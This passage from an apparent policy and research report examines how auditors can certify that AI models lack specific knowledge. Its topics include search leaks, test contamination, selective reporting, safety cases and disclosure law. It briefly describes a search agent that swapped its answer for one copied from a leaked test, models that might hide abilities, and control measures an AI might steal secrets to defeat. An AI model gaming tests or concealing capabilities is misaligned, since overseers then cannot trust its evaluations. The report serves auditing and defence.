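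For 71 per cent of the questions searched on Google, at least one page contained enough information to support a strong inference about the outcome or settle part of it, and for 41 per cent, at least one page contained the explicit answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were higher, at 81 and 55 per cent. The language model's scores matched human reviewers' scores on 76 per cent of a sample, and most disagreements were between neighbouring scores, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall finding.

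Later information got past the filter in four ways:

- **The page changed.** A database of missile launches first appeared in 2017, but its owners had kept adding launches until 2023.
- **Something else on the page was new.** An article from 2016 was itself harmless, but a list of related stories beside it reported a launch in December 2023.
- **The date was wrong.** One page gave its last update as 2020 and mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
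- **Something was missing.** A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which told the reader that there had probably been none.

The first three resemble the faults in dated corpora, where reprints and misdated serials let in later text. The last is harder to prevent, because a search for forbidden words will never find it. It could also affect a private database. If a company deletes one warehouse's record from an otherwise complete list, the gap may be informative.

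El Lahib and colleagues also measured how much the leaks helped. They gave an AI model 93 questions from 2025, each with at least one page that revealed the answer. The model's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with an average of 73 clean pages per question, and 0.108 with about five strongly leaking pages. Nearly all the apparent benefit of searching came from the leaks. The researchers chose these questions because they had leaks, so the effect would be smaller on a typical set.

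They recommend using a fixed copy of the web, made before the cutoff, although they did not test one. A fixed copy also helps with a certificate because an auditor can list, fingerprint and search its pages, as with an enumerated training corpus. A live search engine can return a different page tomorrow. If a live engine ranks the pages in the fixed copy, the order of results may also leak information from after the cutoff, because the ranking reflects what people find relevant today.

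### What the certificate should say about the system

A certificate needs to state its assumptions about everything applied to the weights, including prompts, search tools and further training. A company can enforce most of these assumptions while it hosts the model on its own servers, but almost none after it publishes the weights.

| Condition | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| The system runs the certified weights | The company can ensure this, but outsiders need evidence from the servers | Users can check the fingerprint of their own copy |
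| The prompt does not contain the missing information | Filters can block exact strings, but will miss some paraphrases | Nobody can enforce this |
| Tools and databases do not supply it | The company can remove tools or limit them to a fixed, searchable collection | Users can connect any tool they like |
| Memory does not supply it | The company can switch memory off, or clear it and keep users' notes separate | Users can add any memory they like |
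| Nobody trains the weights further | The company can refuse fine-tuning or inspect the data first | Nobody can enforce this |

The condition on prompts is the weakest for a hosted model. No filter can recognise every way of writing a combination or describing a technique, so for most purposes the certificate should exclude information that the user supplies. It should specify whether the exclusion covers examples as well as facts. Someone who pastes a Python manual into the prompt has supplied a good part of the skill of programming, even without telling the model how to write any particular program.

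If a tool looks up the combination on Monday and the system stores it in memory, the system still has the combination after the tool is removed on Tuesday. The auditor should therefore test the system with its memory in the state users will encounter, or require the company to clear the memory whenever a tool changes.

A developer who releases open weights should limit the claim to the released file, used without tools or further training. A claim about a random secret remains useful after release. For a claim about a skill or a specialist subject, the developer could add an estimate of the cost of restoring that skill or knowledge, giving the method, date and data that the estimate assumes.

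The data may account for most of that cost. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding data out of their figure of 47 to 79 dollars because most of the relevant sequences are already public. In *Deep Ignorance*, the dataset used for the attack cost several thousand times as much as a fine-tuning run. But once someone publishes such a dataset, anyone else who retrains the model pays only for the computing.

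## Testing for ignorance without letting the test leak

Even if a developer documents the corpus, proves the training run and restricts the product, a mistake in any of these steps could let the excluded fact through. Testing the finished model takes little effort and can catch such mistakes. For example, Luo and colleagues found the misdated serials in their 1913 corpus by questioning TypewriterLM.

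A test is better at refuting a certificate than at confirming it, since a model can fail to learn a fact it has seen. The test can also go wrong in four ways. Its questions can get into the training data or the search results. The developer can choose the data or the training run based on test scores. Using a modern model to write the questions or grade the answers can distort the results. The wording of a question can also reveal its answer.

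### Test questions in the training data

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of test leakage in the model Olmo 3. Its developers had reported a score on ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles, but the data for reinforcement learning contained exact copies of at least 49.5 per cent of the puzzles. The model's score rose from 28.4 to 32.9 per cent during that stage, probably because of the copies. Outsiders could find the error only because the training data were public, and the Olmo team has since corrected it.

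Models with secret training data have the same problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a popular test in which models repair real software. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns on each task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the task description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do this from a task's ID alone.

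When a test is used to certify ignorance, leaked questions can make a model look too ignorant as well as too capable, though developers usually worry about the latter. A developer who knows the questions can delete the few documents that answer them and leave the rest of the subject in the corpus. The model will then genuinely fail the test, even though it has learned most of what the regulator cares about.

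The filter in *Deep Ignorance* was much broader than that, but it wasn't independent of the test. O'Brien and colleagues extracted its list of technical terms from papers that the makers of the biology test they used had collected. The low scores may therefore be weaker evidence of ignorance about parts of the subject that those papers don't cover.

Searching the corpus for exact copies of the questions isn't enough, because it misses training examples that pose the same problem in different words, such as two differently written requests for a program that flattens a nested list. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for these too. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks, and for 76 per cent of the harder problems in CodeForces. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data but only 1 per cent of its pre-training data, so the true CodeForces figure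 is probably higher. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5 per cent of these duplicates.

Training on leaked questions can also raise a model's score on questions that stayed secret. Spiesberger's team fine-tuned Olmo 3 on altered versions of half the questions in MuSR, a set of murder mysteries. Accuracy rose from 66 per cent to between 86 and 88 per cent on both halves. In a more realistic experiment, they mixed four altered versions of each of 125 mysteries into 10,000 ordinary training examples. Three models trained on this mixture scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the other 125 mysteries than the same models trained without the additions.

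An auditor therefore can't always fix a leaked test by dropping the questions known to have leaked. If the questions are mysteries built on a common plan, practice on the leaked ones helps with the rest. Dropping questions can work for a test of birthdays, because learning 50 people's birthdays doesn't help with anyone else's.

### Copies of the test on the web

A system with a search tool can find the answers during the test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, gave Perplexity's search agents questions from three public tests. One of the tests was Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions written by experts. For about 3 per cent of its questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the test, with the answers, from Hugging Face. One agent replaced the answer it had worked out with the one it found. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy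 on the affected questions from the three tests fell by about 15 per cent.

Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved pages from that site, possibly because their tools couldn't read its previews. Blocking the site is only a partial remedy, because research papers and blogs also reprint test questions.

If a certificate covers only the weights, the auditor can switch search off. If it covers the whole system, the auditor should save every page the system retrieves and trace each correct answer to its source. An answer copied from the test is a fault in the test, but an answer from any other page means the search tool supplies the excluded information, so the certificate is wrong.

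### Choosing the model with the lowest score

Suppose a developer tries 1,024 generators, trains a small model on the output of each, and keeps the generator whose model gets the most convenient score on a test. This choice can leak up to 10 bits about the test under the earlier bound, since log₂ 1,024 is 10. That is small compared with the 200 bits needed to record the answers to 100 four-option questions, but it could still do harm.

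Choosing which of the 1,024 models to report can change the score a great deal. If all of them guess, they will average 25 per cent, but the luckiest will typically get about 40 per cent and the unluckiest about 12. A developer would report the highest score to advertise a capable model, or the lowest to certify that a model is ignorant.

This does no harm if the models know nothing, but it can hide knowledge they do have. If each of the 1,024 models would average 37 per cent over a very long test, the lowest score on 100 questions would probably be about 22 per cent, which looks like complete ignorance.

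These figures assume that luck affects each model independently. Models trained on similar data tend to miss the same questions, so the real spread would be smaller. But developers can also choose among checkpoints, prompts and scoring methods, even in good faith. A team that tries twenty filters and releases the model with the lowest score has made the same kind of selection.

The auditor can correct for this by retesting the chosen model on new questions, where it should score about 37 per cent. The auditor should also ask for all the candidates' scores, which show how much choice the developer had.

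A score far below chance suggests that the model can identify the right answers and is avoiding them, if the developer didn't pick the model from many candidates. A guesser gets 12 or fewer out of 100 only about once in a thousand tests.

### Questions that give away their answers

The biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used has 1,273 questions with four options each, so random guessing should score about 25 per cent. They found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, probably because the question writers qualified the right answers more carefully than the wrong ones.

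They then gave three language models the options without the questions. Each model chose correctly 50 to 55 per cent of the time, and all three were right on 405 questions. If they had been guessing independently, all three would have been right on about 20.

The strictly filtered model scored 39.9 per cent on the full test. An auditor who compared this with the 25 per cent expected from guessing would probably overestimate how much it knew about the subject, because it scored 49 per cent on the 405 giveaway questions and about 35 per cent on the other 868. As described earlier, its score fell to chance when it no longer saw the options together, so some of the 10 points above chance on those 868 questions probably also came from comparing the options.

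O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405 giveaway questions from their main results, which may have removed some measurement of real knowledge along with the shortcuts. One asks what a certain viral enzyme does, and only one of the options is a true statement, so a model that knows some virology could pick it without seeing the question. The giveaway questions seem to have measured knowledge as well as test-taking skill, since filtering lowered the score on them by 24 points, compared with less than 9 points on the rest.

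An auditor would be safer reporting the two groups separately. The auditor can also run the test with the questions removed, leaving only the answer options, and use that score as the baseline instead of 25 per cent. Questions that require a written answer avoid this problem because they have no options, but someone has to grade the answers.

### When a modern model writes or grades the test

Luo and colleagues built a test called History-Event to look for leaks in historical models. They took 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines and removed those whose descriptions contained a year. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a modern Google model, then tried to explain and date the remaining 2,148. They kept the 1,744 events it got right and had it grade the historical models' answers to the same questions.

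They acknowledge that this favours events the modern model knows. It removed nearly a fifth of the events, presumably the more obscure ones. But a stray document in a corpus, like the mineral yearbook that mentioned Czechoslovakia, may well be about something obscure, and a test limited to famous events could miss it.

The questions also reveal part of the answer. Each describes an event, such as the founding of the International Labour Organization, and asks the model to explain it and give the year. A model trained on text up to 1913 can infer from the name that the organisation involved workers in several countries. Luo and colleagues allow for this with two standards. The strict standard requires the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the description. The relaxed standard doesn't require the year.

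On events after 1930, the version of talkie trained for conversation scored 0.0 per cent by the strict standard and 0.9 per cent, or about nine answers, by the relaxed one. Those answers could be real leaks that lack the date, or plausible guesses that Gemini accepted. A grader that wrongly accepted 1 per cent of answers would produce about as many. An auditor should read all nine or so, which would take only minutes.

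An automatic grader can also reject correct answers. This makes a model look more ignorant than it is, and a certificate based on such failures would be worthless. OpenAI asked experienced engineers to review 138 software tasks that one of its models often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the tasks. The grader for one task rejected any solution that lacked a function with a particular name, although the instructions never mentioned that name.

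Questions in modern language may also make historical models look more ignorant than they are. Luo's team had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite 2,048 questions about everyday activities in the style of the 1800s. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2 to 40.0 per cent, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2 to 54.0. Auditors should therefore question a model in the kind of language its corpus contains.

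### Could the model have answered if it had known?

A laboratory that finds no poison in a sample will usually run the same test on a sample that does contain it, as a positive control. If the test misses the poison there too, the first result is not evidence that the sample was clean. For a language model, the control can be a set of similar questions about things the corpus is known to contain.

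Luo and colleagues likewise point out that, in their own test, questions about later events can measure leakage only if the model can recall earlier ones. The table gives their strict results for five models, with two upper bounds calculated from those results at 95 per cent confidence. TimeCapsuleLLM is the small model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875.

| Model | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled | Upper bound on recall of later events | Upper bound on leaked events |
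|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, conversational | 34.5% of 719 | 0 of 1,025 | 0.29% | 0.85% |
| talkie, base | 2.9% of 719 | 0 of 1,025 | 0.29% | 10% |
| GPT-1900 | 5.6% of 498 | 0 of 1,246 | 0.24% | 4.3% |
| TypewriterLM, 287,860 examples | 6.2% of 576 | 1 of 1,168 | 0.41% | 6.5% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0 of 394 | 0 of 1,350 | 0.22% | none |

The first bound on talkie's recall of later events is the highest rate at which it could plausibly still get nothing right. If it recalled a fraction p of those events, the probability of no correct answers in 1,025 would be (1 − p)^1,025. This falls to 5 per cent when p is 0.29 per cent, so higher rates are unlikely.

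But a model doesn't recall everything in its corpus. The conversational version of talkie recalled only 34.5 per cent of earlier events. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, up to 0.85 per cent of the later events (0.29 per cent divided by 0.345), or about nine, could have leaked. The base model also had a perfect result but recalled only 2.9 per cent of earlier events, so by the same calculation up to about 10 per cent of the later events, or around 100, could have leaked. TimeCapsuleLLM had a perfect result too, but it recalled no earlier events, so we can't use the test to tell what leaked into its corpus.

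The two versions of talkie had the same pre-training and probably know much the same history. They differ mostly in how well they answer questions. An auditor certifying a base model could therefore fine-tune a copy of it to answer questions and test the copy. The fine-tuning examples should not contain any of the excluded facts.

The second bounds all assume, probably too optimistically, that leaked events are as easy to recall as earlier ones. Thousands of books in the corpus may describe a famous war, but a leaked event may appear in only one misdated volume. If talkie recalled only 1 per cent of leaked events, its perfect result would be consistent with 29 per cent of the later events having leaked.

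If the corpus is searchable, the auditor can make the control fairer by testing earlier events that the corpus mentions only once or twice. A developer could also plant invented facts in the corpus before training, some in one document and others in ten or a hundred. The model's recall of each group would show how many documents must contain a leaked fact before the test can detect it.

We know that talkie's corpus contained later text because the model could name Roosevelt's laws. In an earlier run of History-Event, the conversational version gave the correct year for the New Deal, 1933. If that answer had counted under the strict standard, the bound on leaked events would have been about 1.3 per cent. The auditor should therefore ask each question several times.

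Luo and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't require the model to answer questions, measuring how improbable the description and date of each event were under each model, in bits per byte. TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones, as we would expect if most later events were new to it. But a few leaked events would hardly affect an average over more than a thousand, so Luo and colleagues don't consider this enough to rule out leakage.

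A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed so many exam questions that the model is unfamiliar with the test's format. To check for this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from which they had removed the excluded biology. Both models improved by about 2 points on the biology test, and the filtered one remained well behind, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain its low score.

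For skills, Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second test from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. Their own control for the murder mysteries did not meet this standard. Olmo 3 scored 28 per cent on it, and guessing would score about 24 per cent, so the control could hardly have shown whether the model's general reasoning had improved.

### Fixing the weights before choosing the questions

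A developer can't tailor a model to questions that the auditor picks after the model is finished. To make sure of the order, the two sides can proceed as follows:

1. The auditor announces how the test will be scored and which scores are acceptable.
2. The developer commits to one set of weights by publishing its fingerprint.
3. The auditor chooses the questions.
4. Someone runs the test on the weights that match the fingerprint.

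The developer has to commit to a single model. If it could commit to 1,024 models and name one of them after the test, it could still report the lowest score.

If the weights are public, or the developer shares them in confidence, the auditor can run the test without showing the developer the questions. If the developer keeps the weights secret, the auditor needs proof that the reported score came from the committed model. *zkLLMPoT*, published in October 2026, describes a zero-knowledge proof for this purpose.

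For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the commitment takes 138 to 206 seconds, and the developer has to make it only once. Proving the score on one sequence of 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds, and the auditor can check the proof in less than half a second. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the proof takes 131 seconds. These times don't depend on how long the model was trained, because the proof covers only the test.

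The score usually measures the probability the model assigns to a text. An auditor could use this score for a multiple-choice test by submitting each question four times, once with each answer. At 59 seconds per proof, 100 questions would take about six and a half hours, which is reasonable for a formal audit.

The method has several limits:

- The times are estimates. The researchers measured the main operations separately, on artificial numbers with the dimensions of real models, and added up the results.
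- The proof uses a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers. Someone would have to check that the rounded model behaves like the one in use.
- The developer sees the questions in order to compute the score, so the auditor shouldn't use them again for the developer's next model.
- The certificate still needs a separate proof of training.

It also can't distinguish a model that lacks knowledge from one trained to conceal it. The proof would be valid for both.

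### Fresh and secret questions

Fixing the weights before the test achieves little if the test is public, because the developer could have prepared for it. The questions also need to be new. If the model was trained on a program's output, the auditor can run a test generator with a seed drawn after the developer commits to the weights. To test for knowledge of facts, the auditor can draw questions at random from a large collection, such as 100,000 confidential records that the corpus is supposed to exclude.

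Random selection makes it hard to hide a large leak. If 5 per cent of the records leaked and the model could recall all of them, an auditor asking 100 questions would miss the leak only about 0.6 per cent of the time (0.95^100). If the model recalled 34.5 per cent of what leaked, as talkie did with earlier events, the auditor would miss the leak about 18 per cent of the time, and would need about 170 questions to bring that chance below 5 per cent. The auditor is unlikely to find a single leaked record among 100,000 with any practical number of questions.

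Rewording a question doesn't make it new. Training on the altered murder mysteries, which kept the logic of the originals but changed the story, helped about as much as training on exact copies. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest tests that change continuously or draw their questions from a growing pool.

OpenAI recommends having experts write questions privately and password-protecting any test posted online. It also recommends canary strings, distinctive markers that let developers recognise a test file and remove it from their training data. Canary strings don't protect a test from a developer who ignores them.

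If the questions are secret, the developer and the public can't see whether they were fair. The auditor can publish a cryptographic hash of the question file before the test and release the file once the questions are no longer needed. The file should include a long random string, so that nobody can work out short questions from the hash by guessing. The auditor may never be able to release questions about weapons, but a second auditor could inspect them instead.

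Auditors should also be careful about using commercial models to write or grade secret questions. Every question sent to another company's service leaves a copy outside the auditor's control, and that company may be training the next model the auditor has to test. A grading model that runs on the auditor's own computers avoids this.

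## Three certificates written out and judged

A finished certificate has to combine the claim, the specification, the proof of training, the tests and the conditions of use in one short document. The three below are imaginary, though two use published figures for real models.

### A model trained on a program's output

Suppose a developer trains a model with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens of cellular automata, nested brackets and sorting exercises.

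- Claim: The model with fingerprint A has no information about any person's name or any event, except the lottery draw that supplied its seed.
- Specification: A published 10-kilobyte program prints the whole corpus and reads no other files. The vocabulary is the 256 possible bytes, so no text influenced it. The developer published the program and the training code on 1 March, and the seed is the result of a national lottery draw on 8 March. The seed also fixes the starting weights and the order of the data.
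- Proof of training: The auditor repeated the whole run on the same type of hardware and got identical fingerprints for the corpus and the weights.
- Tests: The auditor compared the probabilities the model gives to 10,000 surnames with those it gives to the same letters shuffled, and found no significant difference.
- Conditions of use: The claim covers this file without further training. Anything in the prompt is the user's own information.
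- Expiry: None for this file. Any change to the weights ends the certificate.

Names and events are contingent facts, so the model could know them only from its inputs. The auditor can read the whole program, and the late lottery draw kept the developer from choosing a seed that carried a message. Repeating the run takes only about 3 × 10^17 calculations, or roughly a quarter of an hour on one H100 at the speed reported in the protein study.

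The least certain part is probably the machine-learning library that carries out the training, which can run to millions of lines of code. The auditor can't read all of it, but can check that the developer used an unaltered public release. The test adds little evidence, because a model that has learned to expect repetition might prefer "Abbott" to a shuffled version without ever having seen the name. Even so, an auditor could reasonably be 99 per cent sure of each of the five conditions, which gives about 95 per cent for the whole certificate (0.99^5).

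Hardly anyone needs this model, because it can sort short lists and continue patterns but can't read a question. Training it on ordinary text would make it more useful, but the certificate would no longer apply. The certified file could still be a useful starting point for another model, because the next auditor would have to check only the training data added later.

### A language model with a 1913 cutoff

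The next certificate is for TypewriterLM. The figures come from its developers, but the signed log and the terms are invented.

- Claim: When asked about events from 1914 to 2025 like those in the test, the model with fingerprint B can explain and date at most 0.41 per cent of them, with 95 per cent confidence. It is known to have stated two later facts, the founding of the Czechoslovak republic in 1918 and of the International Labour Organization in 1919.
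- Specification: The corpus is a fixed list of English texts, 54 billion tokens in all, with catalogue dates no later than 1913. For serials, that date may be the year of the first issue. Fine-tuning used 287,860 examples whose answers draw their words from passages in the corpus. Modern language models helped to write and filter the examples.
- Proof of training: The developer supplies a signed log. Nobody outside the company has repeated any of the training.
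- Tests: The model explained and dated 1 of 1,168 later events and 6.2 per cent of 576 earlier ones.
- Conditions of use: No search tool, no further training, and no text from after 1913 in the prompt.
- Expiry: The auditor reviews the certificate whenever someone finds another leaked fact, and withdraws it if the fact came from a whole class of misdated documents.

The simpler claim that the model knows nothing after 1913 would be false, and a single answer about Czechoslovakia would refute it. A claim about a rate can still be true despite a few known leaks, which makes it useful to someone averaging over many events. Suppose an economist tests the model on later events, and without any leaks it would predict 60 per cent of them correctly. If it also recalls 0.41 per cent of the outcomes, its score rises by at most 0.16 percentage points. But the model recalls few of the events it has certainly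 read about, so as many as 6.5 per cent of the later events may have leaked. If all of those leaks led to correct predictions, the score would rise by 2.6 points.

Neither figure would help someone who needs to know that the model has no information about a particular event. For that person, the specification is the weakest part, because it admits serials printed after 1913. The developer could fix this by dating each volume from its title page or leaving out serials. The signed log is also weak evidence for this purpose, though it may be enough for an economist.

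The condition on prompts is harder to meet than it looks because ordinary wording can reveal information. For example, a user who asks about the "First World War" implies that there was a second.

### An open-weight protein model

The last certificate is for a model like the largest one in the protein study by Maiwald and colleagues, with 3 billion parameters and no viral proteins in its corpus. A developer might be tempted to make the claim it contains.

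- Claim: The model with fingerprint C cannot give expert-level help with viral proteins.
- Specification: The corpus is a public collection of protein sequences, minus every sequence labelled as viral. The developer publishes a list of the remaining sequences with their fingerprints.
- Proof of training: A complete record made with *Training Witnesses*, which repeated 1 per cent of the steps at random.
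- Tests: At ranking laboratory measurements of viral proteins, the model scores 0.124 lower than an unfiltered model of the same size.
- Conditions of use: The licence forbids users to train the model on viral sequences.
- Expiry: Twelve months after release.

The proof of training is much better than TypewriterLM's, and the list is easy to search, but neither is enough to support the claim. The test measures how well a model ranks proteins, and nobody has shown what score would amount to expert help. The gap of 0.124 also does not show that the filtered models themselves improved with size.

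The certificate fails completely on the condition about further training. In the study, restoring the missing ability cost less than 80 dollars. A licence will stop only people who obey it, and the expiry date doesn't help because nobody can recall the copies. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, point out that a safety case for an open model needs more foresight for this reason. The claim could become false within days of release without the developer knowing.

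An honest version would read: "As released, this model is worse at ranking viral proteins than an unfiltered one. In 2026, removing that difference cost less than $80 of computing." That claim is well supported, but a regulator would conclude from it that the filter is a minor obstacle. The developer could make a stronger claim by keeping the same model on its own servers and refusing requests to fine-tune it.

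### How this fits into a safety case

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out the standard form of an inability argument, which has six steps:

1. A red team, a group that plays the part of attackers, lists ways in which the system could cause a disaster if nothing restricted it.
2. The team designs simpler "proxy tasks", chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out those plans.
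3. The system fails the tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
6. The red team is nearly as good at finding dangerous plans as real attackers would be.

The protein certificate fails at the third step because fine-tuning restores the ability. It would also fail a sample safety case in Buhl, Sett and colleagues' (2024) *Safety cases for frontier AI*. That sample allows for a year of improvements in prompting and tools, and for further training with about a tenth of the original compute. The protein model needed less than half of one per cent of its original compute to regain the ability.

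Data evidence can replace a test result when the dangerous plan depends on a contingent fact. Suppose an attacker needs the random password to a server. If the password is independent of the corpus and of everything added later, the 1/M proof replaces the third and fourth steps, and it doesn't depend on the tester's skill.

For skills, evidence about training data can only support a test. Goemans and colleagues' template, which covers cyberattacks, shows where that evidence might fit. They start from the claim that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break it down into particular risks. One is that the system might let a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. They then choose proxy tasks, such as exercises in breaking into practice systems, and specify how to run them. At each stage, they list "defeaters",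 reasons the evidence might not support the claim.

If a model fails the exercises, an auditor may suspect that the developer removed only the material the exercises cover, or that the model is hiding its ability. If the corpus is searchable, the auditor can check the first suspicion by looking for related material. The second becomes less likely if the corpus contains almost nothing on computer security. But a model that has read a lot of ordinary code may still work out how to find flaws in it, so the exercises remain necessary.

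Safety cases also differ in how much certainty they require. Buhl and colleagues give the example of defining unacceptable risk as at least a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Of the claims considered here, only those about random secrets involve probabilities that small. Each guess at a seven-digit combination has a one in ten million chance of being right if the other conditions hold, but an auditor will never be that sure that they do. Goemans and colleagues prefer to state the threshold in words because they think a number would suggest more rigour than current evaluations can provide.

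Clymer and colleagues expect inability arguments to matter less as AI systems improve. Developers would rely next on control, meaning that safeguards stop a capable system from doing harm, and then on trustworthiness, meaning that the system behaves well even though it could do harm. Eventually they might have to defer to AI advisers. This seems right for certificates about skills, since a developer can hardly argue that a model lacks a skill it plainly has.

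Certificates about secrets may last longer because control often depends on secrets. A company may protect a server with a random key, or choose at random which of a model's actions a person will inspect. Even a very capable model can't deduce the key or the choice. It might steal them, though, and no certificate about training data would rule that out.

Borrowing safety cases from aviation and nuclear power also raises a more basic problem. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that engineers in those industries design a system to a specification, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's abilities after training. Specifying the corpus restores some of the engineers' approach, but even a complete description of the data does not specify what the model will be able to do.

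### What the law requires now

The two main disclosure laws, one in the European Union and one in California, require developers to provide a summary of their training data, but they don't require anything like these certificates.

The EU's AI Act has required one since 2 August 2025 for new general-purpose models, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August.

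Compliance was slow at first. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January found four published summaries and one similar document from Microsoft, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website that grades the summaries, listed 80 of them and another 46 models that seemed to lack one. The site gave OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. It gave Anthropic's summary for Claude Fable 5.1 and a related model a C and a D+.

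Better grades would not turn these summaries into evidence of absence. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning, which is more than many model cards do. But it leaves gaps that matter for a certificate:

- Large developers have to name only the top 10 per cent of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content. Smaller companies can name 5 per cent or 1,000 domains.
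- They don't have to list individual works or give the exact mix of sources.
- They can describe some private datasets in general terms if the datasets are not publicly known.
- A company that modifies someone else's model reports only the data it added, along with the name of the original model.
- The AI Office checks whether the summary is complete, but not whether the developer used any particular text.

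A note of the safe's combination could therefore be on any of the unnamed domains, and the summary would still comply. In practice, summaries disclose even less. In August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but didn't give the version, so an auditor can't tell which pages to search.

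A summary can still refute a certificate, as it would if the developer of a 1913 model listed a modern web archive among its sources. Developers must also name the general-purpose models that generated their synthetic data, if those models are on the market, so an auditor knows which teacher models to investigate.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" covering 12 topics, including the sources of the data, when the developer collected them, and whether the developer used synthetic data. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into broad categories, such as public material and data from partners, so a reader could not tell from it whether a given document influenced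 a given model.

The law is in force, but xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that it compels speech and destroys trade secrets. On 4 March 2026, a judge refused to block enforcement while the case continues. An appeals court heard arguments on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could undo other AI disclosure laws.

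### What certification costs

xAI's objection would apply with much more force to a full certificate. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's argument that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company has since argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. The judge was not persuaded, and criticised what Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes as "generalizations and hypotheticals". But that ruling concerned a high-level summary. A complete list of documents would plainly reveal more, and a company could make a stronger case for keeping it secret.

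Developers can reduce this drawback by showing the list only to an auditor. The public then has to trust the auditor, at least until zero-knowledge proofs become fast enough for large models.

Copyright gives developers, especially those with the most to fear from lawsuits, a reason to avoid certificates. A developer often has no right to republish the texts it trained on, and a complete list of them would help authors decide whether to sue. A corpus of old books or program output largely avoids this problem, which is one reason the easiest models to certify are so unlike the ones most people use.

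A certificate can leak the private data it covers. To certify that a model doesn't know the birthdays of 1,000 private individuals, someone has to collect those birthdays and search for them. Publishing the statement "no document contains 295174" would reveal the safe's combination. The developer should let the auditor search in private and publish at most a hash whose input includes a long random string.

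A list of exclusions can do similar harm when the developer has removed a subject from the training data. An auditor needs to know exactly which documents were removed and why, but someone who wants to restore the ability can use the same list to choose what to train on. The developer can publish only the general category, such as viral proteins, and give the detailed list to auditors. This protects little if the category is enough to find the data, as it is for most viral proteins.

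The filter also hinders legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers who would benefit from better predictions about viral proteins. With open weights, they can restore the ability for the same 80 dollars as an attacker, so the filter hinders them only slightly and gives the public little protection. If the company hosts the model and refuses fine-tuning, the filter protects the public more but also hinders researchers more. The company could reduce this harm by giving approved researchers a separate, unfiltered model.

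### A layer of protection or a source of false confidence

The best argument for certificates is that they can fail for different reasons from other safeguards. Suppose a company hosts the filtered protein model and monitors its use. As an invented example, if monitoring misses 10 per cent of attempts at misuse and the model can still give useful help in 30 per cent of cases, 3 per cent of attempts succeed, assuming the two failures are independent. But a thief who copied the weights would escape the monitoring and could also retrain the model, so both safeguards would fail together.

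Specifying the data is also useful even without proof of complete ignorance. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that a group of AI researchers and policy organisations supporting the law told the court that undisclosed data can hide personal information and leaked test questions. An auditor with the full list could find both, even if the certificate's main claim were wrong.

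The case against certificates is that people will remember the verdict and forget its conditions. Buhl and colleagues report a similar criticism from other industries, that safety cases give a false sense of assurance because they are so hard to write and review well. Most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical evidence either way.

Training-data certificates seem especially prone to this problem. The protein certificate's impressive cryptographic record could easily make a reader more confident in a claim that can be overturned for 80 dollars. A developer can also choose to certify whatever is easiest. For example, a company could truthfully certify that its chatbot doesn't know the combination of one particular safe, but the certificate would be useless. Regulators should therefore choose the claims themselves, starting from the harm they want to prevent,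 and should not let a developer skip a capability test because it has a certificate about its data.

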